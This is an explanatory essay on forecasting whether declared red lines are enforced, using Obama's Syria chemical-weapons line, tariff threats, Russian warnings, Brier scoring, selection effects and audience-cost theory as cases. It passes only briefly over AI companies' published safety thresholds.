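# How well observers predict whether declared red lines will be enforced

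## What is a declared red line, and how is a prediction about it scored?

A red line is a declared limit on conduct, with a stated or implied consequence for crossing it. Governments draw red lines around nuclear programmes, chemical weapons, borders and trade. The phrase is fairly new in diplomacy, but the practice is old. Since 2023 AI companies have published similar limits, saying that if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, they will add safeguards or delay the work. Anyone whose plans depend on such a limit has to predict whether the consequence will follow. Scholars, intelligence analysts, forecasting crowds and traders all make these predictions, and some express them as numbers. To judge how accurate they are, we need fixed definitions and a scoring rule.

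### Terms

Robinson, Diehl and Pack's *Crossing the Red Line*, a study of the legal limits on red lines, treats them as a form of coercive diplomacy in which one state tells another which actions may bring punishment. The word "may" leaves declarers a good deal of room, so a forecaster needs tighter terms. A crossing is an act or event that breaches the declared limit, whether or not the declarer admits it. Enforcement means that the declarer imposes the consequence it announced or, for an AI company, that it does what its own policy said would follow. A government can therefore respond forcefully to a crossing without enforcing its line, if the response is not the one it announced.

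Credibility is the probability that an observer or target assigns to enforcement after the line is crossed. Resolve is the declarer's actual willingness to enforce it despite the consequences. Observers can only estimate resolve from speeches, troop movements and the likely consequences of enforcement, including legal ones. The UN Charter permits force in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and Robinson and colleagues argue that a target may take a threat less seriously if carrying it out would be illegal.

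A deterrent threat is meant to prevent an action, while a compellent threat is meant to stop or reverse one. Turkey's 1998 demand that Syria expel the Kurdish militants of the PKK was compellent. Compellent threats usually carry a deadline, so observers know when to check for compliance. Deterrent threats stay in force indefinitely, and the target's inaction is weak evidence that they worked, since the target may never have meant to act. When either kind of threat works, there is nothing to enforce. In 1992 the United States threatened Algeria with sanctions over the secret construction of a reactor. Algeria later ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and nobody learned whether Washington would have carried out the threat. An AI company's limit on its own models doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the company both declares the limit and has to keep it.

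### The Syrian red line

On 20 August 2012, during Syria's civil war, a reporter asked President Barack Obama whether he envisaged using the US military there, if only to keep the country's chemical weapons safe. Obama replied that he had not ordered military engagement so far, but that "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" would cross a red line and change his calculus (White House, 2012). He said there would be "enormous consequences" but did not specify them.

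Reporters inferred what would follow if the line were crossed. The Los Angeles Times' *Obama warns Syria against using chemical or biological weapons* (2012) described a red line for US military intervention. The Associated Press's *Obama calls WMD his 'red line' in Syria* (Klapper, 2012) described the point at which the administration could feel forced to intervene militarily. This was a fair reading, given the question Obama was answering.

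The first test came in the spring of 2013. The White House told senators that US intelligence believed, with varying confidence, that Assad's government had used small amounts of sarin, a nerve agent. Asked whether Syria had crossed the line, a US official replied, "We're not there yet," according to Brookings' *Is Obama's Red Line a Green Light?* Obama told reporters that an intelligence assessment did not establish when or how the weapons had been used, according to a transcript in the Washington Examiner. The Brookings commentary, which drew on Syrians with contacts in the security services, reported that the regime thought it had to test the line. In June the administration concluded that the regime had used sarin and promised the rebels military support, but it did not strike.

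On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. US intelligence estimated that the attack killed more than 1,400 people. Unlike earlier attacks, this one could not be called small, and most commentators expected a military response.

The fullest dated forecast came three days later, when the security analyst Paul Rogers called the probability of a single US military response "very high" in *Syria*, a column for openDemocracy (Rogers 2013). He argued that a sustained air campaign would be unpopular at home, senior commanders were wary of it, and Russia would veto any UN mandate. Doing nothing, however, would make Obama look weak and inconsistent, and might invite more gas attacks. A single punitive salvo of cruise missiles, justified on the model of the 1999 Kosovo war, was a middle course. Rogers thought that if Obama chose it, the strike would most likely come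 within the next 72 hours.

By 28 August, predictions of a US strike on Syria had grown firmer. Sanati (2013), in *Investors are overreacting to Syrian fears*, passed on reports that one could come as early as the next day. The columnist Bay (2013), in *Beyond Obama's Red Line*, wrote that the White House was signalling that military action was "all but certain", and remarked that Obama, unlike George W. Bush before the Iraq war, had not gone to Congress for support. EIA's *Global crude oil supply disruptions and strong demand support high oil prices* (2013), from the US government's energy statistics agency, put the rise in Brent crude since the chemical attack at up to $7 a barrel, or 6%. But the price had already risen 15% between mid-April and the eve of the attack, as refineries wanted more crude and unplanned outages in Iraq, Libya and elsewhere cut supply, so the later rise is weak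 evidence that traders expected a strike.

People inside the government expected a strike too. Jeffrey Goldberg (2016) reconstructed the week in *The Obama Doctrine, in the President's Own Words* from interviews with Obama and his advisers. By his account, Secretary of State John Kerry made a forceful public case for action on 30 August and expected the strike the next day. In the meetings after Ghouta, only the chief of staff, Denis McDonough, had explicitly warned against intervening. Late on the afternoon of 30 August, Obama decided he was not prepared to authorise a strike, and took McDonough for a walk.

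On 31 August, in *Statement on Syria* (2013), Obama announced that he had decided the United States should take military action against the regime, and that he would first ask Congress to authorise it. He said that he had the authority to act alone and that the military had told him a strike would be as effective in a month as the next day. He acknowledged that many people had advised him against asking Congress, and said that the British Parliament's refusal to back military action that week had undoubtedly influenced them. A week later analysts thought the vote could go either way, according to Dawn's *Syria and the oil market vultures* (2013). Neither chamber held the vote. On 10 September Obama asked congressional leaders to wait while diplomats pursued a Russian proposal, and four days later Kerry and the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, announced a deal in Geneva. Al-Monitor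 (2013) reported that the deal gave Syria seven days to declare its chemical weapons sites and until November to admit inspectors, and required all the weapons to leave the country by mid-2014.

The commentators had read the visible signs correctly. The preparations were real, and nearly all the president's advisers favoured a strike. But the commentators misjudged Obama's own resolve, and so did his secretary of state, who had far better access.

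### Was it enforced?

If the announced consequence was a military strike, the answer is no. Brookings' *The end of the U.S.-dominated order in the Middle East* gives 30 August 2013 as the day Obama decided not to enforce his line. DePetris (2023), in *Reassessing Obama's Syria red line ten years later*, doubts that a strike would have changed much, and still writes that Obama "decided not to enforce it". (Whether the retreat hurt American credibility elsewhere is a separate and contested matter.)

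In 2012 Obama promised enormous consequences without specifying military strikes, and the forced surrender of Syria's chemical arsenal is arguably one such consequence. Common Dreams (2013) quotes him saying that the surrender plan emerged "only with a credible threat of U.S. military action". The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Joint Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) argued that Assad could avoid strikes only by verifiably giving the weapons up. On this view, the threat worked and made strikes unnecessary.

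How good that answer looks depends on the year it is given. The last of Syria's declared chemicals left the country in June 2014, close to the target date, and an observer that summer could reasonably have called the disarmament a success. But Syria later amended its declaration 20 times without satisfying the inspectors, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). In May 2026, after Assad's fall, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) found a large undeclared cache. It included rockets of the type that hit Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*, and aerial bombs matching those that fell on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical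 weapons means for Syria*. So the regime had kept part of its arsenal and crossed the line again. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported that Syria's new government had destroyed at least 42 bombs by September 2026, the first such work since 2014.

Obama's 2012 red line is still better scored as not enforced in 2013. His original warning may have been vague, but on 31 August 2013 he said he had decided on military action, and he did not take it. The Geneva deal is best treated as a new line. Robinson and colleagues classify the warning against using chemical weapons as a deterrent threat and the demand to give them up by set deadlines as a compellent one. Syria met part of that demand and cheated on the rest.

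### Crossing, enforcement and timing

Forecasts about red lines tend to conflate whether the target will cross the line, whether the declarer will enforce it if the target does, and whether enforcement will come by a given date.

A forecast that tests a red line's credibility must be conditional, meaning that it counts only if the line is crossed. Suppose two observers both put the chance of a US strike on Syria at 6%. One thinks there is a 10% chance that Assad will use gas and a 60% chance that Obama will strike if he does. The other thinks gas is 60% likely and a strike in response only 10% likely. They hold opposite views of Obama's resolve, but if Assad doesn't use gas, both have forecast well and the outcome doesn't show which view was right. Even with conditional forecasts, the crossings are not a random sample, because targets are more likely to cross lines they think are bluffs.

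Organisers of real forecasting tournaments have mostly asked about events other than enforcement. *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, by Moore, Swift and colleagues, reproduces the questions from a contest that the US intelligence community funded between 2011 and 2014. One question, which opened three weeks before Obama's remark, was about crossing the line, namely whether Syria would use chemical or biological weapons before 1 January 2013. Another was whether any foreign force would fire on, invade or enter Syria during 2012. It closed on 3 October, when Turkish artillery shelled Syrian positions after a mortar round killed civilians in a Turkish border town, an exchange unrelated to chemical weapons. After Ghouta the organisers asked about a UN resolution, the first round of inspections and a deadline for destroying the most dangerous chemicals,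 but no question in the list names a US strike.

One item did combine all three parts. Forecasters had to predict whether the International Monetary Fund would announce sanctions on Argentina before 1 February 2013 if it announced before 20 December 2012 that Argentina had failed to supply adequate growth and inflation data. The IMF's board censured Argentina on 1 February 2013, one day too late to count. A forecaster who correctly judged that the Fund was willing to act but was slightly wrong about when would have lost points.

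A forecast without a date can hardly fail. Someone who predicted in August 2013 that America would one day bomb Assad's forces for using gas could claim to have been right in April 2017, when President Donald Trump ordered a missile strike on a Syrian air base after the attack on Khan Shaykhun. But that strike came under a different president, responded to a different attack and arguably enforced a different red line.

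### Scoring a forecast

The base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which the event happened. If declarers enforced three of the last ten comparable red lines that were crossed, the base rate is 30%, and a forecaster who knows nothing else about the eleventh should start with that estimate.

The Brier score measures how far forecasts fall from outcomes. It is the average of (p − o)² over all forecasts, where p is the forecast probability, between 0 and 1, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Some tournaments use an older version that adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.

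Take ten crossed lines, of which three end in enforcement, and four forecasters:

| Forecast | Squared gap on each of the 3 enforced | Squared gap on each of the 7 unenforced | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% every time | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 50% every time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30% every time | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 60% on the enforced, 20% on the rest | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.076 |

The forecaster who always says 80% does much worse than one who always says 50%. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events happen, and this forecaster is badly calibrated because the events happened only 30% of the time. For anyone who gives the same probability every time, the score is the sum of two parts. The first is the squared distance between the forecast and the base rate, here (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.25. The second is the score they would get by always forecasting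 the base rate, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The total is 0.46.

Calibration is only part of skill. The forecaster who always says 30% is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a firm line from a bluff. The forecaster in the last row can tell them apart and scores far better, despite being too cautious in both directions. Always saying 30% is also harder than it looks, because the forecaster has to know the base rate in advance.

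Ten cases are also too few to settle whether the true enforcement rate is 30% or 50%, though they can reveal gross overconfidence. If declarers enforced 80% of such lines, enforcement in three or fewer of ten cases would occur less than once in a thousand tries, so the record is strong evidence against the 80% forecaster. If the true rate were 50%, the same result would occur about one time in six.

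A single forecast is much weaker evidence about a forecaster's judgement. Rogers wrote "very high" in the summary of his column and "high" in the text, with no figure. If he meant 90%, his forecast of a strike scores 0.81; if he meant 75%, it scores 0.56. Both scores are bad, but one miss does not show that the estimate was unreasonable, because an event with a 75% chance of happening fails to happen a quarter of the time. Only a run of forecasts can separate bad judgement from bad luck, which is the reason for holding forecasting tournaments. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe these as competitions on equal terms to find out who gives the more accurate probabilities.

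A forecast's score also depends on when it is made. Horowitz explains in *Good judgment in forecasting international affairs and an invitation for season 3* that teams in the US-funded contest had to give a new collective probability every day. When asked whether inspectors would finish their first round in Syria before 1 December 2013, his team's forecasters began uncertain but settled on the right answer well before the event. Daily scoring rewards forecasters who reach the right answer early. Someone who put the chance of a US strike at 90% until 31 August and 5% from the middle of September would have been right at the end but badly wrong in late August, when the forecast mattered most.

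### What makes red lines hard to score

Vague consequences make a prediction hardest to score. Almost any response could pass for "enormous consequences", and a critic could dismiss almost any as falling short. The trigger was also vague, since "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons sets no quantity, and an official could deny in good faith that a small release had crossed the line. Bay wrote that the line was "rhetorically specific but proved to be operationally fuzzy".

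Declarers also sometimes respond only in part. Military support for the rebels in June 2013 hurt Assad, but it fell well short of what reporters had taken Obama to mean. Even the strike widely expected in August might not have settled whether the red line had been enforced. Bay doubted that a short salvo would penalise Assad at all, and thought Assad could declare victory simply by surviving. A yes-or-no score can't capture partial responses unless whoever writes the question specifies beforehand how strong a response counts as enforcement.

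Whether a line has been crossed is sometimes disputed. Between April and June 2013, the Obama administration went from publicly describing suspected sarin attacks in Syria as unproven to describing the same attacks as established. If scoring had relied on the administration's account, a forecast conditional on a crossing would have been void in May and in force in July, with no new attack in between. Declarers have a motive to delay, since admitting a crossing forces a decision they may wish to avoid. For that reason, the definition of a crossing ignores whether the declarer admits it. But someone still has to rule on the facts, and an outside judge will often have less evidence than the government that is stalling.

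Finally, declarers sometimes redefine their lines, which complicates scoring. In September 2013 Obama said that he had not set a red line and that the ban on chemical weapons came from the world. The Washington Free Beacon compared these remarks with his 2012 statement, which had covered moving the weapons as well as using them. After Ghouta, movement was no longer part of the argument. A company creates the same problem if it rewrites its safety policy shortly before one of its models reaches the old limit.

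The remedy is to settle the wording on the day of the forecast and score against that version. Good Judgment Open's *Will the United States formally reopen its embassy in Damascus* is a carefully worded example. It had a closing date of 20 September 2025 and counted only an actual reopening, not an announcement. The embassy could be in a new building, but it had to be in Damascus or the surrounding governorate. The final crowd forecast was 5% and the embassy stayed shut, so that forecast scores 0.0025. A comparable question for August 2013 would have asked whether US forces would strike a Syrian government target inside Syria, in declared response to a chemical attack, before 1 January 2014. The removal of the chemical stockpile would have needed a separate question.

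## How often are declared threats carried out?

Headline figures from several counts of past threats range from about a quarter to 100%, and much of the spread comes from differences in the denominators. To estimate a base rate, a forecaster needs the share of defied threats that were carried out, leaving out threats that worked. Most of the published counts include those too, and one widely used dataset of military threats is built around how often targets gave in instead.

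### Military threats

The highest figure is for the United States. Chamberlain (2016), in *It is Time to Drive a Stake into the Heart*, examined every international crisis involving the United States between 1945 and 2007. She found that whenever a target refused to comply with an explicit compellent threat of force, the United States carried out the threat.

Chamberlain's rate of 100% has the right denominator because it counts only refusals, but it covers a narrow class of threats. She leaves out Obama's 2012 warning to Syria because he meant it to deter. A president who names both a demand and a military consequence has probably already decided that he is willing to fight, so her finding may not apply to less specific warnings.

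Following through did not make targets give in. They conceded in 55% of the Cold War crises in which Washington issued a compellent threat, but in only 25% of those since. Iraq in 2003 suggests one reason. Interrogations of Saddam Hussein after his capture, and recordings that US forces seized, indicate that he believed the threat of attack but doubted that the Americans would do what it took to overthrow him. He could have correctly predicted that the United States would attack, but he misjudged the scale of the attack.

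*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) covers 210 episodes worldwide in which one state explicitly demanded a material change from another and backed the demand with a threat of force, either in words or through military manoeuvres. Targets complied in full in 87 of them, or 41.4%. The follow-through rate would be the share of the other 123 episodes, in which the target complied partly or not at all, where the challenger then used force. Sechser codes the use of force as a separate variable, so one could calculate this rate from the data after deciding whether a small raid counts as carrying out a threat of invasion.

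Sechser kept threats that look insincere in hindsight, such as probes by a state hoping for an easy win, because the insincerity was often not clear at the time. Excluding known bluffs would push the follow-through rate close to 100% by construction. Sechser also did not require threats to include a deadline. Some theorists, including Thomas Schelling, hold that a compellent threat must have one, but Sechser reports that explicit deadlines are rare because leaders like to keep their options open. As a result, it is often unclear when a military threat falls due, and a state that has done nothing for six months may be bluffing or may just be slow.

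### Sanctions

Economic sanctions offer far more cases. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes a dataset of 1,412 cases in which one or more states (the "senders") threatened or imposed sanctions to change another state's policy. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 cases (60%) and only threatened them in 567 (40%). In the first version of the dataset, which covered 1971 to 2000, senders imposed sanctions in 527 of 888 cases (59%).

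The 845 cases include some in which the sender imposed sanctions without threatening them first, so 60% is not a follow-through rate. Many of the 567 threats went unfulfilled because the target gave way or negotiated a settlement first, not because the sender lacked resolve. Counting settlements, 262 of the dataset's 576 successes came at the threat stage.

Subtracting those 262 from the 567 leaves 305 threats that the sender did not carry out and that brought no known concession, which allows an estimate closer to the rate a forecaster needs. If every sender that imposed sanctions had threatened them first, senders would have carried out 845 of 1,150 threats, or 73%. Unannounced sanctions lower that figure. If 300 of the 845 came without warning, it falls to 64%. The rate could also be higher than these estimates, because in 388 cases the dispute was still running or the coders could not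 establish how it ended, and some of those targets may have quietly conceded. The totals support little more than the conclusion that senders carry out these threats more often than not.

The definition of a threat is also broad. A draft bill or an official's remark that sanctions were possible could open a case. In the dataset's first version, 74% of threats were specific about the demand, but only 47% about the consequence. Coders closed a case if a year passed without further news of the threat. Formal ultimatums from heads of government are probably carried out more often than the threats in this dataset as a whole.

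The cases are also not all independent. In the early 2000s the United States threatened one country after another to obtain treaties exempting Americans from prosecution by the International Criminal Court, and that campaign accounts for 71 cases. Those cases are better evidence about one decision in Washington than about sanctions in general.

### Trump's tariff threats

In January 2026, Nicole Gorton-Caratelli and Chris Kennedy of Bloomberg Economics reviewed 49 tariff threats, including new trade investigations, that Donald Trump had made since his election in November 2024. He had followed through on about a quarter of them and had withdrawn or not yet imposed about 43% (Treasury & Risk, 2026). The rest, roughly a third, fell somewhere in between, presumably including investigations still in progress. Gorton-Caratelli and Kennedy found that Trump tended to retreat from the threats that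 drew the most attention, those that would have sharply raised the average US tariff or endangered the trade truce with China.

Trump has imposed more new tariffs than any American president in at least a century, even though he has carried out only a fraction of those he threatened, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Tariffs Do Bite But Unrealized Threats Are Stacking Up* (2026).

The one-in-four figure mixes threats that targets defied with threats that targets satisfied and announcements that made no demand. *These Trump tariff threats never materialized in 2025*, an Associated Press review (Grantham-Philips, 2025), has examples of each. In March 2025 Trump threatened a 200% tariff on European wine and spirits unless the European Union dropped a planned 50% tariff on American whiskey. The EU postponed its tariff and Trump never imposed his, so the threat may have worked. In May he announced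 a 100% tariff on foreign films without naming anything a foreign government could do to avoid it, and he had not imposed it by the end of the year.

Trump's threat against drug companies comes closest to a red line he failed to enforce. In September 2025 he said that from 1 October he would put a 100% tariff on branded drugs unless the maker was building a plant in America. The demand, the consequence and the date were all clear. The date passed without a tariff, although the administration announced deals on drug prices with particular companies.

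Events since January 2026 have made any such tally harder to keep. In February the Supreme Court struck down the sweeping tariffs that Trump had announced in April 2025, and the administration began replacing them under other laws. PPAI's *Trump 2.0 Tariff Tracker Summer 2026 Update* (2026), from a trade association for the promotional-products industry, reports that a temporary surcharge reached its legal limit of 150 days in July and was replaced by tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on 60 economies. The official reason for the new tariffs was that those economies had failed to keep out goods made with forced labour. A tariff counted as a threat carried out in January could therefore be void in February and partly back in force by August, for a different stated reason.

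Individual outcomes in 2026 remain mixed. *The Emperor's Wardrobe Malfunction*, a column by the trade specialist William Reinsch for the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Trump carried out his threat against Brazil, but with so many exceptions that the impact would be small. He seemed to have forgotten his threats to punish Canada for the smoke from its wildfires and Spain for not cooperating in the war with Iran.

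### How investors learned to discount the threats

After the Liberation Day tariffs threw financial markets into turmoil and Trump quickly paused them, investors learned to sell assets when he made threats and buy them back when he retreated. The Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong coined the term "TACO", for "Trump always chickens out", to describe this pattern, according to the South China Morning Post's *Donald Trump carries out only 1 in 4 tariff threats*. Foreign governments also adapted, according to Reinsch, moving from panic in April 2025 to a more practised routine of negotiating, signing loosely worded agreements and then delaying.

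In January 2026 Trump made four sweeping threats in under three weeks, aimed at Canada, South Korea, Iran's trading partners and the countries that backed Greenland against him. Investors had become more selective in reacting to his threats, but they still reacted to some. Treasury & Risk described investors and executives as mostly shrugging the four threats off, while the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that US stocks and Treasury bonds plunged as the row over Greenland escalated, then rebounded when Trump announced a deal.

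Some discount was clearly right, but discounting the threats to zero is dangerous. If Trump carries out a quarter of his threats, someone who always forecasts 0% gets a Brier score of 0.25, the same as someone who always forecasts 50%. Forecasting 25% each time improves the score to 0.19. The Brier score also doesn't measure the stakes. An investor can lose heavily on the one threat in four that Trump carries out, despite being right about the other three.

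Investors' discounting of Trump's threats may also change how often he carries them out. If falling markets helped persuade him to retreat in April 2025 and again over Greenland, his record of retreats comes partly from periods when investors took him seriously. When investors stay calm, that pressure disappears, and the old rate may no longer apply. It is uncertain how much of the pressure came from markets. Josh Lipsky of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, credited Europe for standing firm over Greenland and preparing a retaliation package, and either the European response or the market fall could have been enough to make Trump retreat.

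CSIS described the market reaction to Trump's threat of a 50% tariff on Canadian goods as restrained, and could not yet say whether he would back off. Talks failed, and he imposed the additional 50% on 22 August 2026, according to PPAI. The restrained reaction is poor evidence that investors had expected him to back off. By Reinsch's figure, the new tariffs affected less than 5% of imports from Canada, so even investors who fully expected them would have had little reason to sell.

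### Russia's warnings over arms for Ukraine

Since Russia's invasion in 2022, Western governments have sent Ukraine tanks, F-16 fighters and American ATACMS missiles, and Ukraine has used Western equipment against targets inside Russia as well as in occupied territory. Observers had thought many of these steps would cross Russian red lines, and President Vladimir Putin had made nuclear threats since the start of the war. The nuclear use or direct war with NATO that observers feared did not happen. Some Western commentators and Ukraine's President Volodymyr Zelensky concluded that the allies could do almost anything without worrying about escalation.

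DePetris (2024), in *The claim that Russia doesn't possess any solid red lines*, calls Putin's nuclear threats up to that point sabre-rattling, but thinks it irresponsible to assume there is no risk of escalation. When he wrote, President Joe Biden was deciding whether to let Ukraine fire Western missiles deep into Russia. Biden allowed it that November. Russia's response within days was far less than people had feared: it fired a new type of ballistic missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

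Crossing several red lines without a severe response is weaker evidence of low risk than it may seem. Suppose Western governments crossed ten Russian red lines, each with a 10% chance of a severe response. The chance of getting through all ten without one would be about 35% (0.9^10). That outcome would be unsurprising, yet few governments would knowingly run a one-in-ten risk of nuclear war. The record would be strong evidence against a 50% risk at each crossing, because the chance of ten crossings without a severe response would then be about one in a thousand.

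The steps were also not chosen at random. The Biden administration wanted to keep Ukraine in the fight while avoiding a direct war with Russia, so it had good reason to start with the help it thought least likely to provoke Moscow and hold back the rest. The lines that Western governments have not crossed, such as the one against sending their own troops into combat, may be much firmer than the ones they crossed.

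### The selection effect

The political scientist James Fearon set out the general form of this problem in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002), which tried to resolve a dispute about how often deterrent threats succeed. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had identified 58 crises in which one state threatened another and a third state warned the first one off, and they judged that the warning had worked in 34, or almost 60%. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same cases, accepted only ten as real deterrence encounters and found at most two successes. The two pairs agreed on the definitions and mostly attributed the gap to differences in how they had interpreted the cases.

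Fearon's explanation is that, before a crisis begins, a state considering a challenge estimates how likely the defender is to fight. Making a threat and then backing down hurts a government politically at home, so a state that only hopes for easy gains will avoid a line it expects the defender to enforce. A state that challenges such a line anyway must want the prize badly enough to risk war, and another warning is unlikely to stop it. A state that expected little resistance may only be probing, and even a doubtful warning can make it stop.

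Among the crises that occur, then, the most believable warnings should fail most often. Fearon adds that belief in a warning does not cause the failure. In any given crisis, a more believable warning is still more likely to work. But Lebow and Stein had discarded the cases in which either side's intentions looked doubtful, so they kept the crises in which a warning was least likely to work.

He illustrates the argument with two German decisions. In 1903 Germany sent warships to make Venezuela pay its debts, expecting no resistance from the United States. President Theodore Roosevelt concentrated naval forces in the Caribbean, and Germany accepted arbitration, although Roosevelt was not very likely to go to war over it. In 1914 Germany backed Austria's ultimatum to Serbia knowing that Russia might well fight. Russia's mobilisation convinced German leaders that it would fight, but they went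 ahead anyway.

Fearon picked the cases as illustrations, so they show that his theory can fit the history but don't test it. Lebow and Stein argue instead that leaders bent on a challenge fall into biases that make them ignore warnings or react violently to them. Until Britain declared war, German leaders kept doubting that it would fight. Fearon thinks some of this doubt was reasonable because Britain had an incentive to bluff.

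Fearon starts from the idea that states avoid crossing red lines they believe are firm, which is enough to distort the base rate of enforcement. Suppose governments have declared 100 red lines. Sixty are firm, and governments would enforce 90% of these if they were crossed. The other 40 are weak, and governments would enforce only 20%. Targets cannot be sure which lines are firm, but they guess well, crossing 5% of the firm lines and 50% of the weak ones.

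| | Lines declared | Declarer would enforce | Targets cross | Declarer enforces after a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 60 | 54 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Weak | 40 | 8 | 20 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 62 | 23 | 6.7 |

Declarers would enforce 62% of all the lines if targets crossed them, but they enforce only about 29% of the lines that targets do cross (6.7 of 23). An observer who relied on a record of crossings would wrongly conclude that most red lines are bluffs.

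The gap between the enforcement rate for all lines and the rate after a crossing depends on how well targets guess which lines are firm. If they crossed 23% of both firm and weak lines, the rate after a crossing would be 62%, the same as for all lines. If they crossed 20% of the firm lines and 50% of the weak ones, it would be 46%. The gap can also arise only if some lines are firm and others weak. Chamberlain found no bluffs among explicit American ultimatums, and if there were none, targets could not have picked them out.

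Morgan, Bapat and colleagues say on their sanctions project's web page that sanctions that would be effective usually succeed as threats, so studying only imposed sanctions makes the tool look weaker than it is. Selection may also help explain an odd result in Sechser's data. Nuclear-armed states that threatened states without nuclear weapons won full compliance in only 6 of 33 episodes, compared with 81 of 177 other episodes. States ready to give in to a nuclear power may do so before it threatens them. Sechser prefers the explanation that yielding to a powerful state does more damage to the target's reputation, which gives it more reason to hold out.

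### Which base rate to use

A government that is thinking of testing a declared line, and has no special knowledge of the declarer, should assume a 62% chance of enforcement. Assuming 29%, based on the record of past crossings, would be a serious mistake.

After a crossing, the forecaster should start from a 29% chance of enforcement, because the target's decision to cross is evidence that the line is not firm. In the example, a crossing lowers the chance that the line is firm from 60% to 13% (3 in 23). A target's decision not to cross is weaker evidence that the line is firm. Declarers would enforce about 72% of the 77 uncrossed lines.

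The 29% figure is also the one to use for a conditional forecast, such as whether the United States will strike if Syria uses chemical weapons. The line is still intact when the forecaster answers, but the forecast applies only if the target crosses it.

The lower rate also assumes that the target saw the line and chose to cross it. Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, draw a similar distinction between nuclear threats that grow out of a crisis states had the chance to avoid and threats that take the target by surprise. They argue that when states could have stayed out, those that remain are so evenly matched in commitment and capability that nobody can predict the outcome. By the same reasoning, an accidental crossing, or one by a target that did not know about the line, is poor evidence of whether the line is weak, and the forecaster should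 stay near 62%.

The percentages in the example are invented, and nobody knows the real mixture of firm and weak lines. The historical counts don't show it, because they mostly record threats that a target had already chosen to defy or satisfy. They are useful for forecasting what happens after defiance, but they probably understate the chance that an untested line will be enforced.

In August 2013 this reasoning would have lowered the estimated probability of an American strike on Syria. The United States had not struck after the smaller attacks that spring, so Assad's regime had some reason to think the red line was weak when it crossed it again at Ghouta. American military preparations after Ghouta were strong evidence that a strike would come, and a careful forecast had to weigh both.

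## Does declaring a line in public make enforcement more likely?

Three decades of tests give only partial support to the theory that declaring a red line in public makes enforcement more likely. Political scientists call it the theory of audience costs, meaning the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and backing down. If that damage is large, a forecaster should raise the estimated chance of enforcement after a public declaration. Many observers also expect leaders to find it hard to walk away from a line they have drawn in public. Rogers expected a strike on Syria in August 2013 partly because doing nothing would make Obama look weak and inconsistent.

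### How a public threat could bind a leader

James Fearon set out the theory in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). He models a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. The political penalty for backing down grows as the public confrontation continues.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, stress that the audience cost is the additional penalty a leader suffers for having made a threat before giving way. The leader also suffers for losing whatever the dispute was about, and would do so even without having made a threat.

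In Fearon's argument, a public threat makes retreat worse for the leader who made it. Leaders who would not fight foresee this and hesitate to make threats, so the target can infer that a leader who does make one is more willing to fight than the average leader. Some leaders who would not have fought before making a threat will also fight afterward, because retreating has become worse than fighting. Fearon calls these leaders locked in. The target gives way if it sees in time that its opponent is locked in, but the two sides go to war if both lock themselves in before either has learned enough about the other.

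The condition for enforcement is a simple inequality. Let v be what upholding the line is worth to the leader, c the cost of enforcing it, and a the audience cost. After a crossing, the leader gets v − c by enforcing and −a by backing down, and so enforces if

v + a > c

Without a public threat, a is zero and the condition for enforcement is v > c. The declaration therefore changes the decision only for leaders whose cost of enforcement, c, lies between v and v + a.

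A leader who intends to back down if defied can still expect to gain by declaring a red line if q × v > (1 − q) × a, where q is the chance that the target complies, v is the prize if it does, and a is the penalty for backing down.

The table shows what three hypothetical leaders would do if a target defied a line worth 4 to each of them. The target has a 50% chance of complying, and the leaders differ only in how much they would lose by enforcing the line.

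| Cost of enforcing | No public declaration | Audience cost of 5 | Audience cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Enforces | Declares, then enforces | Declares, then enforces |
| 6 | Backs down | Declares, then enforces | Declares, then backs down |
| 12 | Backs down | Stays silent | Declares, then backs down |

When the audience cost is 5, every leader who declares a line will enforce it, although only one of the three would have enforced it otherwise. The leader facing a cost of 12 stays silent, because a bluff has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 5, for an average loss of 0.5. The leader facing a cost of 6 declares and then has to enforce, because backing down would be worse. When the audience cost is 1, all three declare and only one enforces, so observers can't tell from a declaration which leader is firm.

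The example unrealistically holds the target's behaviour fixed. If targets learned that declarations backed by an audience cost of 5 were reliable, more of them would comply. Once the chance of compliance passed about 56%, the leader facing a cost of 12 would gain by bluffing too. High audience costs make bluffing rarer but don't necessarily eliminate it.

The theory therefore needs audience costs to be large, not merely positive. It also needs targets to notice them.

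### Do voters punish empty threats?

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, produced the first direct evidence that audience costs exist. He ran experiments within surveys of the American public. Respondents read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. In one version the president stayed out, and in another the president threatened to use the US military to push the invaders back but did nothing when the invasion continued. Tomz also varied the invader's strength and motives and the American interests at stake, so that respondents would not fill in those details for themselves.

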